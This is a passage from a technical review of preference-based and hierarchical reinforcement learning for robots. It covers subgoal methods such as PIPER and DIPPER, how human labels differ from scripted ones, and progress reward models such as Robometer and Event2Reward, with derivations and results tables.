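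$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\tau^+)-S(\tau^-))}}.$$

Minimising it trains the high-level policy directly on the comparisons.

Two assumptions in this derivation are doubtful. The first is that the current state and the subgoal determine the next state. In a two-level agent, the next state also depends on the low-level policy, and changes in that policy are the problem DIPPER is meant to solve. The second is that two attempts share a starting point. The tasks place the goal at random, and the maze task also places the walls at random, so this holds only if the agent deliberately makes both attempts from the same set-up.

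### What the penalty does

Take a state with two possible subgoals and suppose the program rates them equally. The low-level policy has mastered A, with a value of 3 out of a possible 3. On B it gets 1 out of a possible 3. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, a tie means that the two scores must match:

$$\log\pi_H(A)+0=\log\pi_H(B)+2$$

The policy therefore chooses A 88% of the time. The penalty worked as intended, because the comparison gave no reason to prefer either one.

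HPO uses the plain value $V_L$ instead of the shortfall, and its printed loss adds the value where it should subtract it. For the same example, the condition becomes $\log\pi_H(A)+3=\log\pi_H(B)+1$, and the policy chooses A, the subgoal it has mastered, only 12% of the time. HPO did better in experiments with the value term than without it, so the code may well have the right sign. An implementation based on the paper needs the printed sign reversed.

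DIPPER's penalty has the right sign but uses a less suitable quantity, the shortfall of $V_L$ from $V_L^*$. No policy can reach a subgoal inside a wall, for example, so both values are zero and there is no penalty. HPO would rule out this subgoal because it requires a subgoal's value to exceed some small positive number. A learned distance such as MENTOR's would also mark it as far away.

$V_L^*$ is unknown in practice, so DIPPER replaces it with the value function obtained after a few more training updates. The shortfall then measures how fast the estimated value is rising. It is largest for subgoals the agent is just learning to reach, which are usually the most worth practising.

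### Who or what supplied the preferences

| Experiment | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|
| PIPER, five tasks | Program, from task success and the value term |
| Single-level comparison method in PIPER | Program, from task success |
| PEBBLE, tested alongside PIPER | People |
| HPO, four tasks | Program, from task success |
| DIPPER (2026), four tasks | Program, from task success |

*DIPPER* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the first version of that work, shows a human annotator in its overview diagram. The 2026 version uses no human-annotated preferences, according to its ethics statement.

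The one test with people used PEBBLE, the single-level method based on clip comparisons, which did poorly on every task. Singh and colleagues report neither how many people took part nor how many labels they gave, so the result is hard to interpret. Participants were not asked to compare sequences of subgoals, so the test did not measure how well people can do this.

On every task except the maze, the low-level policy still learned partly by imitating one human demonstration. The other methods also used the demonstration, so the comparisons are fair in this respect. But no experiment on these tasks leaves it out, and it may have done more than the preferences to get the agent started.

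DIPPER's preferences can't help until an attempt succeeds. It scores attempts against the real goal without hindsight relabelling, so every comparison before then is a tie. If 1% of attempts succeed, about 2% of random comparisons would be between a success and a failure. HuGE and MENTOR instead used labels to guide the agent before it had ever reached the goal.

### Results on robot-arm tasks

All three methods were tested on four simulated tasks: moving a gripper through a randomly generated maze of four rooms, picking up and placing a block, pushing a block, and a kitchen task that involves opening a microwave. PIPER was also tested on a fifth, placing a hollow block over a vertical post. All results are averages over five runs.

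PIPER passed 50% success on difficult tasks where most of the alternatives made little progress. These included a plain two-level agent, hierarchical actor-critic and a single-level agent trained on the same kind of scripted preferences. Removing parts of the method had different effects on different tasks:

| Part removed | Maze | Pick and place | Push | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value term | Slightly worse | Much worse | Much worse | Slightly worse |
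| Hindsight relabelling | Slightly worse | Much slower | Much slower | Slightly worse |

Singh and colleagues also trained a single-level agent on a hand-written reward that gave feedback throughout the task. This agent beat PIPER on the maze and pushing tasks, but did worse on pick and place and failed in the kitchen. So when a designer can write a good reward, it works better than preferences derived from success.

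DIPPER did better than all the alternatives on pick and place, pushing and the kitchen task, with improvements of up to 40%. HPO's best improvement was 35%. In the maze, DIPPER did worse than three methods that use no preferences: hierarchical actor-critic, SAGA (which trains a second network to keep subgoals suited to the current low-level policy) and RAPS (which uses hand-designed movements). DIPPER's absolute success rates were modest, and the scales of its graphs are marked only up to 40% for pick and place and 30% for pushing.

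When Singh and colleagues compared DIPPER with PIPER, they removed PIPER's hindsight relabelling to make the comparison fair, since DIPPER has none. DIPPER did better on three tasks, but relabelling had sped PIPER up considerably on two of them, pick and place and pushing. The experiment supports training directly on preferences over training through a reward model when neither method relabels, but it doesn't show that DIPPER beats PIPER as published.

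### Two measures of stability and feasibility

Success rates alone don't show whether the subgoals improved, so Singh and colleagues also measured the average distance between each proposed subgoal and the place the agent reached, and the low-level policy's expected reward for the proposed subgoals. DIPPER had consistently shorter distances and higher expected rewards than a version lacking the value term, a plain two-level agent, hierarchical actor-critic and RAPS. In the earlier HPO experiments, the distance was also shorter than for the plain two-level agent, both during and after training.

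The distance is good evidence that the agent can reach its subgoals. The expected reward is weaker evidence, because DIPPER's loss contains a term based on the same low-level value estimates, and each method's expected reward is estimated by its own network. As with the share of subgoals reached in GEAR, an agent could score perfectly on both measures by always proposing its current position, but DIPPER's success on the harder tasks shows that it doesn't always do this.

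Neither measures instability directly. To do so, one could give the low-level policy the same subgoal from the same state at several points in training, record how much the outcome changes, and then check whether the high-level policy's training signal changes with it.

### Two-level methods without preferences

Other researchers have worked on the same two problems using only the task's reward. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute many bad subgoals to hindsight relabelling at the high level. If the agent aims for a point behind a wall but stops in front of the wall, relabelling records the place where it stopped as a subgoal it reached. The high-level policy then learns to make many short, ineffective moves.

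Their agent plans a path of waypoints to each subgoal over a graph of the goal space, and stores the outcome in one of three ways:

- If it reaches the subgoal, the high-level policy receives all the reward collected on the way and the episode continues.
- If it fails, the stored attempt ends there with a reward of zero.
- If it fails after reaching some waypoints, the memory also records the last of these as a subgoal that it did reach.

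This makes reliability part of a subgoal's value without a separate penalty. Suppose reaching the final goal gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. A direct subgoal that the agent reaches half the time is worth 0.5. A detour through two subgoals, each reached 90% of the time, is worth 0.81, so the agent learns to take the detour. In PIPER and DIPPER, the success score does not depend on whether the agent reached its subgoals, so the value term has to account for this.

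An agent that avoids failure may stop exploring, so Hwang and colleagues added a separate exploration policy. It picks the final goal, the most promising subgoal or a rarely visited region, each a third of the time. They report higher success rates and faster learning than earlier goal-reaching and two-level methods on a range of long tasks. The method assumes that the designer knows the goal space in advance.

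Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, reward predictability instead. A network learns the range of places where the agent may end up after pursuing a given subgoal for a fixed number of steps. The high-level policy receives extra reward for choosing subgoals with a narrow range of outcomes. In their example, a robot may squeeze through a narrow doorway, but it reaches a nearby hallway junction more reliably, so the junction is a better subgoal. They added this reward to the adjacency method of Zhang and colleagues and tested it on three tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. Over five runs of five million steps, the combined method did better than the original adjacency method and HIRO.

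Predictability is an imperfect guide, since a robot that walks into a wall also ends up in a predictable place. Srivastava and Jerath add their reward as potential-based shaping so that it won't change the best policy. But their potential depends on the chosen subgoal as well as the state. When the shaping terms cancel along a trajectory, the remaining term depends on the first subgoal, so the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the agent corrects for the potential when it chooses a subgoal.

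These methods make it harder to say what the preferences in PIPER and DIPPER add. A program that derives comparisons from task success adds no information to the success signal and discards some, because a label records which sequence did better but not by how much. Any benefit must come from how the agent learns. DPO, for example, avoids estimating high-level rewards from outdated experience. To isolate that benefit, one could give a plain two-level agent the same success signal, hindsight relabelling and value term, but no comparisons. None of the three papers includes that agent, and none tests Strict Subgoal Execution or S3 on the same tasks.

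### From subgoals to language-model agents

Comparing whole sequences can also penalise good subgoals. When DIPPER rejects a maze attempt with 15 subgoals, training lowers the probability of all 15, even if only the last one was a mistake. The same happens with language-model agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete a task. Comparing single steps would locate the mistake, but a step often can't be judged without seeing what follows.

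*Hierarchical Preference Learning*, presented at ICLR 2026, applies preferences to language-model agents at an intermediate scale by comparing groups of steps. If an agent makes one mistake in 30 steps, rejecting the whole trajectory also penalises 29 sound steps, while rejecting a group of five penalises only four. The group may still be long enough to show whether a small part of the task went well. Like subgoals, these groups divide a long task into pieces that can be judged separately, but a person or program has to decide where each piece begins and ends.

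Replacing comparisons with a written specification, as in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, could restore some of what PIPER lost by leaving people out. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a person might prefer a path that avoids hitting the walls, while their program checks only whether the agent reached the goal. A person could state that preference in one sentence but would need many comparisons to convey it. However, a specification covers only what its writer thought of in advance, and a person watching two attempts may notice a problem it omits.

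## How people's choices differ from scripted labels (2021 to 2026)

Most of the results so far were obtained with scripted labels. A script compares two known scores and normally gives the right answer, whereas people make mistakes, skip questions and may judge by a different standard. Researchers have studied these differences mainly with short clips of behaviour, so the findings apply to some subgoal methods more than others.

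### Simulated teachers with human failings

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark whose scripts imitate human failings one at a time. Every simulated teacher knows the true reward in each clip:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it errs most often on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
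| Skipping | Refuses to answer if both clips earn less than a tenth of the agent's average |
| Undecided | Calls clips equal if they differ by less than a tenth of that average |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

In a clip of 50 steps, the short-sighted teacher puts 65% of the weight on the last ten steps and 1% on the first ten.

The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Lee and colleagues used it to test PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 reward-model method. Both often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers, and softening the labels to limit the effect of mistakes hardly helped. Skipped questions and ties were much less of a problem. They led to better results than perfect answers when a four-legged robot learned to walk, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model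 on a difference that hardly matters. Lee and colleagues don't list the short-sighted teacher among those that worked well or those that caused trouble.

Short-sightedness should matter little in HuGE and GEAR, because people compare single states and don't have to remember earlier steps. It could matter more if people had to compare whole sequences of subgoals, as a program does in PIPER and DIPPER.

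### A crowd against a script

All these teachers use the script's definition of good behaviour. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether real people agree with that definition. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, with 1,000 labels per task. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

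The table gives average scores over ten runs, as percentages of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. In the first round, people and the script labelled the same clips.

| Task | Matching labels, first round | After one round: people / script | After the last round: people / script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 66 / 54 | 61 / 96 |
| Walk | 75% | 87 / 69 | 80 / 91 |
| Run | 58% | 101 / 96 | 53 / 60 |

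Human labels worked better than scripted ones at the start, when the robot was mostly flailing. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties, which the crowd often gave but the script never did. After the last round, scripted labels worked better on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide an agent that is already close to the target behaviour.

Another explanation is that people wanted slightly different behaviour from the agent. The participants agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first, which random mistakes would not explain. The final scores also come from the reward function behind the scripted labels, so any difference in taste counts as a failure. The "walk" the crowd taught was a run, with both feet off the ground at once.

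The early rounds matter most for subgoal methods. People have to point the agent towards the right doorway, but the agent can learn the fine details of movement through practice. However, each label here combined 50 votes, whereas a label in HuGE is one person's answer.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Foresight*, also compared the choices made by human and simulated teachers and the behaviour of the resulting agents. They point out that real unsolved problems come without a simulated teacher. Each of the 18 users took part in only one condition, so the study could reliably detect only large differences.

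### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. But most short clips of football contain no goal, and viewers can still tell which team is playing well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones.

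Let $\sigma$ be a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward from $s$ under the best policy. Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula but score the clips differently. The standard model scores a clip by the reward collected in it, or partial return:

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_t r_t$$

The regret model scores it by its regret with the sign reversed. In a deterministic environment, regret is

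$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\bigl(R(\sigma)+V^*(s_n)\bigr).$$

Suppose every step in the four rooms maze costs 1, and the agent is 10 steps from the goal along the corridors. In clip A it takes two steps towards the left doorway, and in clip B it takes two steps away from it:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −2 | −2 |
| Steps to the goal at the end | 8 | 12 |
| Regret | −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 | −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 |
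| Chance of preference, by reward | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of preference, by regret | 98% | 2% |

Most people would surely choose clip A.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. On choices held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the person's actual choice. Regret therefore described the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

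In a random environment, regret also doesn't depend on luck, because it compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action. Buying a lottery ticket is therefore a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. A person who sees only final states, as in dynamical distance learning, can't tell a good decision from a lucky result. They may pick an outcome that the agent reached by a risky route and will rarely reach again.

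### Why such a score is not a distance

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the learned score has a different meaning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it approximates the optimal advantage, which is the regret of a single action with the sign reversed. In the maze, it would be:

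| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Step towards the goal along the route | 0 |
| Stand still | −1 |
| Step away | −2 |

These scores are the same everywhere in the maze. A correct step scores 0 whether it is in the start room or is the last step into the goal. A goal selector that treated the score as closeness to the goal would wrongly rate the two places as equally close, so it would be as likely to send the agent back to the start room as to the edge of the goal room.

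The distance can still be recovered by adding up the scores. If an agent starts $D_0$ steps from the goal and takes $n$ steps with scores $A_t$, its new distance is

$$D_n=D_0-n-\sum_t A_t.$$

For clip B this gives 10 − 2 + 4 = 12. In practice, errors in the learned scores would add up too.

HuGE and GEAR largely avoid the problem by asking which of two states is closer to the goal, regardless of the actions that led to them. MENTOR is more affected because it can compare subgoals proposed in different places. Suppose the agent proposes the left doorway when it is in the start room, and a point slightly further from the exit than its current position when it is in the top left room. The second subgoal is closer to the goal, but the first is the better decision. MENTOR's script would choose the second and a person might choose the first, which could explain some of the disagreement between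 people and the script. Bougie and Ichise show both subgoals from the same state, so the one closer to the goal is usually also the better decision.

Knox and colleagues prove that using an exact advantage score as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. This reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, and it speeds up learning because each step's reward already shows whether the action was right.

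A learned score, however, includes an arbitrary constant. Adding 1.5 to all three scores in the maze doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but an agent then earns 0.5 per step for standing still. If the episode ends at the goal, the agent earns more by never reaching it. Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by adding zero-reward steps after the finish to the clips in the training data. The problem can affect methods that turn clip comparisons into a reward, but not HuGE's choice of breadcrumb, which stays the same when every distance shifts by the same amount.

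### Training people and rewording the question

Instead of changing the model to suit people, one can try to get people to answer as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The table shows whether each change moved people's choices towards the intended standard by a statistically significant amount:

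| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

The first change requires the true reward, so it is useful only as a test. The last, rewording the question, takes almost no effort. One group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", another answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the control group said which path they preferred. The question about decision-making may have had little effect because people already leaned towards regret. In the test with two games, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

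When people's choices fitted the model better, the learned reward was usually better too. One exception was a group who learned to calculate partial return and then judged clips from the same game. Their choices fitted the model better than the control group's, but the reward learned from them was worse. The groups were small, the game was simple, and nobody in these experiments compared subgoals. Still, the results suggest that "Which is closer to the goal?" is a safer question for a goal selector than "Which is better?"

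A person's answer can also depend on what they think the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In its simulations, labelling as if the agent were perfect was often a poor choice. This matters most for comparisons of proposed subgoals, because someone who overestimates a robot may favour a narrow doorway that it can't get through. MENTOR's distance limit and GEAR's filter give some protection because both estimate the robot's abilities from its own experience.

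### Scores that follow the wrong feature

Even perfectly accurate labels can produce a bad score. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 scripted comparisons for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks. The models predicted new comparisons well, but agents trained on them mostly failed:

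| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction therefore correlated with success, and the reward model learned to reward this movement instead of closeness to the mouth. An agent trained on this reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this agent above one that fed the person properly, so the failure came from the reward, not from the policy's training.

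*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the game CoinRun can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin, because the coin is always on the right. A goal selector that learns to prefer goals further left in the start room of the maze makes the same kind of mistake.

As with wrong labels, the risk is greatest for methods that use the score as a reward, including the high-level policies of MENTOR and of Bougie and Ichise, although the task's own reward partly corrects the latter. HuGE is less exposed, and its later questions can cover the mistake, because a person can reject the state once the spoon has been behind the head. Tien and colleagues fixed their comparisons in advance, so no later question could cover such a mistake.

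Images make the problem harder because they contain far more numbers than the two coordinates the selector receives in the four rooms. Each image from HuGE's real robot contained 12,288 numbers, and one person gave about 130 labels for the sock task, so a great many wrong rules could fit the labels. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, performance improved greatly. Leaving out relevant inputs is also harmful. In the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model's inputs didn't include the food, and the robot spilled it on the way to the mouth. GEAR could have this problem because it needs a compact description of the state, which may omit something that people notice in the picture.

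### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

A correct label can also be of little use if it concerns behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used PEBBLE to train an agent to cross an open square to a goal. They compared asking about clips drawn at random from the agent's memory, clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and clips of recent behaviour. The first two methods often picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent with its next steps. Asking about recent behaviour worked much better. On walking and running tasks, performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions came from the whole memory.

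Most subgoal methods already collect feedback on recent behaviour. Dynamical distance learning shows people the latest episodes, HuGE compares recently visited states, and MENTOR worked better with recent proposals in its tests. PIPER and DIPPER are more vulnerable to outdated feedback because they keep learning from stored comparisons of whole sequences, including sequences that the current high-level policy would no longer propose.

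Old answers remain more useful for a goal selector, because HuGE may choose any state in its memory as a subgoal. GEAR also returns to the start after every success, so places it left long ago become relevant again. Asking people only about recent states reduces the number of labels needed, but if the selector has overrated an old state, the error may go uncorrected until the agent returns there.

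## Progress models trained on elapsed time and trajectory comparisons (2022 to 2026)

The agents described so far mostly learned distances from their own attempts at a single task, so they had to start again for each new task. Since 2022, researchers have also trained large networks on videos of many robots doing many tasks. Such a network estimates how much of a task is complete, from 0 to 1, and a robot can use this progress measure on a task it has barely tried. Most recent versions start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and has already learned from large amounts of both.

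The standard training label is elapsed time. In a successful recording with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$. Dividing by $T$ puts slow and fast recordings on the same scale. Like the step counts behind the dynamical distance, these labels need no human judgement, but they describe the person or robot in the recording rather than the agent that will use the score.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robot behaviour, including three early ones that shaped this approach. VIP (2022) learned to represent images so that the distance to a goal image could measure how much of the task remained. Rank2Reward (2024) learned only the order of frames, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the later frame treated as preferred. GVL (2024) used an existing vision-language model without further training. It presented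 a video's frames in shuffled order, so the model could not simply count them, and had the model estimate how complete the task was in each.

### Time keeps rising when progress falls

Suppose a robot has ten seconds to put a cup on a shelf. It lifts the cup after three seconds, drops it after five, picks it up again after eight and puts it on the shelf after ten. The time labels for these moments are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The label rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the cup lies on the table.

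Developers can train only on clean demonstrations, but then the network gets no examples of a dropped cup. Progress rises with time in these demonstrations, so a network can fit the labels equally well by recognising the state of the task or by recognising only a late stage of the arm's movement. These two methods give different predictions once an agent starts exploring and frequently drops things.

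ReWiND (2025) made up for the missing setbacks by playing parts of successful videos backwards with decreasing progress labels. This teaches the network that progress can fall, but not what a real setback looks like. In a reversed video, the gripper lowers the cup gently back to the table, whereas a dropped cup slips and tumbles. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that real setbacks unfold forwards in time.

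The usual test of a progress model has the same weakness, because it measures how closely predicted progress follows time in successful videos, so any steadily rising score passes. The survey therefore includes a test of 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labelled with the actual state of the task. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select the good ones, but within an attempt, the scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

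### Robometer: learning from failed attempts

Failed attempts are plentiful, but nobody knows what progress label to give each of their frames. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing whole attempts, since a successful attempt is better than a failed one at the same task whatever labels the frames should have.

Their model, Robometer, takes an instruction and one or two videos, with eight frames from each during training. It has three outputs, or heads, on top of a shared vision-language model:

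- The progress head estimates progress at each frame of the first video. Its usual label is $t/T$, which training spreads over the nearest two of ten bins.
- The success head estimates whether the robot has finished the task at each frame.
- The preference head estimates which of the two videos better carries out the instruction.

Training minimises the sum of three losses,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}+\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}.$$

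All three are cross-entropy losses, which are small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The preference loss has the same form as the loss for HuGE's goal selector, but the preference head takes both videos as input together instead of scoring each separately. When Liang and colleagues used separate Bradley–Terry scores, the model's ability to rank attempts fell by about half.

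A program made Robometer's comparison labels, without people comparing videos. It used three kinds of pairs: attempts at the same task with different outcomes, videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and a normal video with a rewound copy. Some human judgement still went into the labels because the outcomes came from existing collections. In one collection, people had scored how much of each task a robot completed.

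The training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. About 140,000 of these trajectories come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

The table shows how adding the comparisons changed results on videos from new scenes. The ranking score measures how well the model's final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order. It is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relation.

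| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Comparisons doubled the ranking score but hardly changed the correlation with time, which confirms that this correlation is not very informative. The best earlier model scored 0.50 for ranking. Of the three kinds of comparison, rewound videos mattered most. Without them the ranking score fell to 0.48, so much of the benefit came from labels that needed no human annotation.

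Robometer also helped a real robot arm learn to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. The arm started with a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 55% when it learned from RoboReward, an earlier model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. Part of the difference came from how accurately the models detected success, because an attempt ended when success was detected. RoboReward produced 45 false detections during training, often when the robot had picked up the wrong object, while Robometer produced none.

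In this experiment, the robot received −1 per step until it succeeded, plus the predicted progress. Adding progress directly can change which behaviour is best. Three steps at a progress of 0.5 give a total reward of −1.5, while ten steps at 0.9 give −1, so the robot may learn a slower route with higher predicted progress. Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in progress.

### Event2Reward: marking the moment of a setback

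When an agent is rewarded for changes in its progress score, it is important that the score falls at the right moment. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares moments within the same attempt. It is hard to say how much progress a robot has made after it drops a cup, but it is clearly less than just before the drop.

Their model outputs a progress score $p_t$ for the current moment, based on the instruction, the first image, the last five images and, if available, a picture of the finished task. Time labels from clean successes set the scale. For other attempts, annotators mark events, and each kind of event restricts the score relative to a reference score $p_a$ from just before it:

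| Event | Restriction on later scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls for a while | Stay within 0.02 of $p_a$ | $[\lvert p_t-p_a\rvert-0.02]_+^2$ |
| No further progress before the end | Don't exceed $p_a$ | $[p_t-p_a]_+^2$ |
| Loss without recovery | Fall at least 0.1 below $p_a$ | $[p_t-p_a+0.1]_+^2$ |
| Loss followed by recovery | Fall below both $p_a$ and the recovered score $p_r$ | $[p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m]_+^2$ |

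As before, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The margin $m$ is normally 0.1 but shrinks when the reference scores are close to zero. Suppose the model scores the cup at 0.45 before the drop, 0.48 on the table and 0.50 after the robot picks it up again. The penalty is $(0.48-0.45+0.1)^2\approx0.017$, and it is zero if the score on the table is 0.35 or lower. The margin only sets a minimum gap, so nobody has to measure how much progress the robot lost.

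These relations indicate which of two states is closer to the goal, the same kind of judgment that people made for HuGE, but here both states come from one attempt, one before and one after an event that someone has located.

During policy learning, the reward model stays fixed and its score $p_t$ is the shaping potential, so each step adds $\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t$ to the task's own reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, a rise from 0.40 to 0.45 adds $0.99\times0.45-0.40\approx0.046$, and a fall from 0.45 to 0.30 subtracts 0.153. If the model wrongly raises its score from 0.45 to 0.48 when the cup falls, the robot receives about 0.025 in extra reward for dropping it.

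Under the shaping theorem, such mistakes still don't change which policy is best, but they can slow learning. In the simulated experiments, Nie and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, so a failed attempt that reaches a progress score of 0.9 loses 0.9 at the end. The score therefore changes the timing of the robot's feedback without giving it a lasting reward for almost finishing.

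### A controlled test of two kinds of comparison

Nie and colleagues tested whether to compare whole attempts or moments within them. They trained several reward models from the same vision-language model and initial checkpoint, with the same number of updates. The models trained on comparisons of whole attempts and those trained on relations between moments used the same 2,559 additional attempts: 1,720 failures and 839 successes that included a stall or setback.

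Each reward model then guided a robot arm on four simulated household tasks. The arm started with a fixed pretrained policy and learned small corrections to the policy's actions. Every combination of task and reward model had five runs of 1.2 million steps, each with a different random seed.

The task columns and the first average give the success rate in percent, averaged over all of training. The last column gives the average success rate at the final evaluation. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

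| Reward model | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 7 | Task 9 | Average | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (success reward only) | 1.4 ± 1.0 | 30.4 ± 29.6 | 3.5 ± 5.3 | 24.5 ± 30.9 | 14.9 ± 8.1 | 27.1 ± 24.4 |
| Time labels | 6.6 ± 7.8 | 29.4 ± 18.5 | 5.5 ± 8.6 | 37.0 ± 25.4 | 19.6 ± 10.1 | 46.1 ± 15.2 |
| Time labels and whole-attempt preferences | 16.1 ± 18.7 | 31.0 ± 29.1 | 6.0 ± 9.0 | 24.4 ± 23.2 | 19.4 ± 14.3 | 46.9 ± 30.5 |
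| Relations only | 6.8 ± 12.8 | 13.4 ± 15.4 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 11.8 ± 23.4 | 8.3 ± 7.9 | 17.9 ± 14.6 |
| Time labels and relations | 24.2 ± 15.7 | 48.9 ± 14.3 | 19.8 ± 26.3 | 53.8 ± 8.8 | 36.7 ± 7.8 | 74.7 ± 14.2 |
| As above, with the relation loss off | 13.2 ± 16.3 | 30.4 ± 22.1 | 5.7 ± 7.0 | 27.2 ± 17.7 | 19.1 ± 7.6 | 53.0 ± 14.8 |

Adding relations to the time labels nearly doubled the average success rate during training. Preferences between whole attempts made no difference when added, even though the preference model picked the successful attempt in 95% of new pairs across ten tasks, and in 98% across the four tasks in the table.

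Results varied widely between runs. On task 7, the best method's final success rate was 52.8% with a standard deviation of 48.6, so some runs succeeded almost every time and others almost never. The standard deviations reflect only variation in policy training, because Nie and colleagues trained each reward model once. But the models with time labels alone, with preferences, and with the relation loss off all averaged between 19% and 20%, so the best method's 17-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in training one reward model.

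### Why a verdict on the whole attempt is not enough

A label that prefers a success to a failure fits many different progress curves. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, carries it, drops it, reaches for it and runs out of time. Here are three possible sets of scores for those five moments:

| Scores in the failed attempt | Shaping reward for the drop |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.401 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.001 |
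| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | +0.096 |

A successful attempt whose score climbs steadily to 1 beats all three sets of scores, so the preference label can't distinguish between them. Only the first set penalises the drop properly. A relation requiring the score to fall by 0.1 when the cup drops rules out the other two. Successful attempts have the same problem, since they may contain setbacks that a favourable verdict doesn't show.

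The test also put the preferences at a disadvantage because a separate head learned them, so they could affect the progress score only through the network that both heads shared. A loss that compared sums of the progress scores, as Christiano and colleagues did with clip rewards, would have constrained those scores directly, but it still would not have located the setback. Relations also contain more information, since marking one frame out of 100 supplies up to 6.6 bits, while a comparison of two attempts supplies at most one.

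Robometer's results don't contradict this. Its preferences greatly improved the ranking of whole attempts. Liang and colleagues also found that they sped up learning on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, but the robot has less chance of dropping an object in these tasks.

Training on relations alone did worse than using no reward model because the scores collapsed to between about 0.001 and 0.005, so the shaping reward almost vanished. Scores near zero satisfy most of the restrictions with little penalty. The comparisons again gave an order without a scale, and the time labels restored it.

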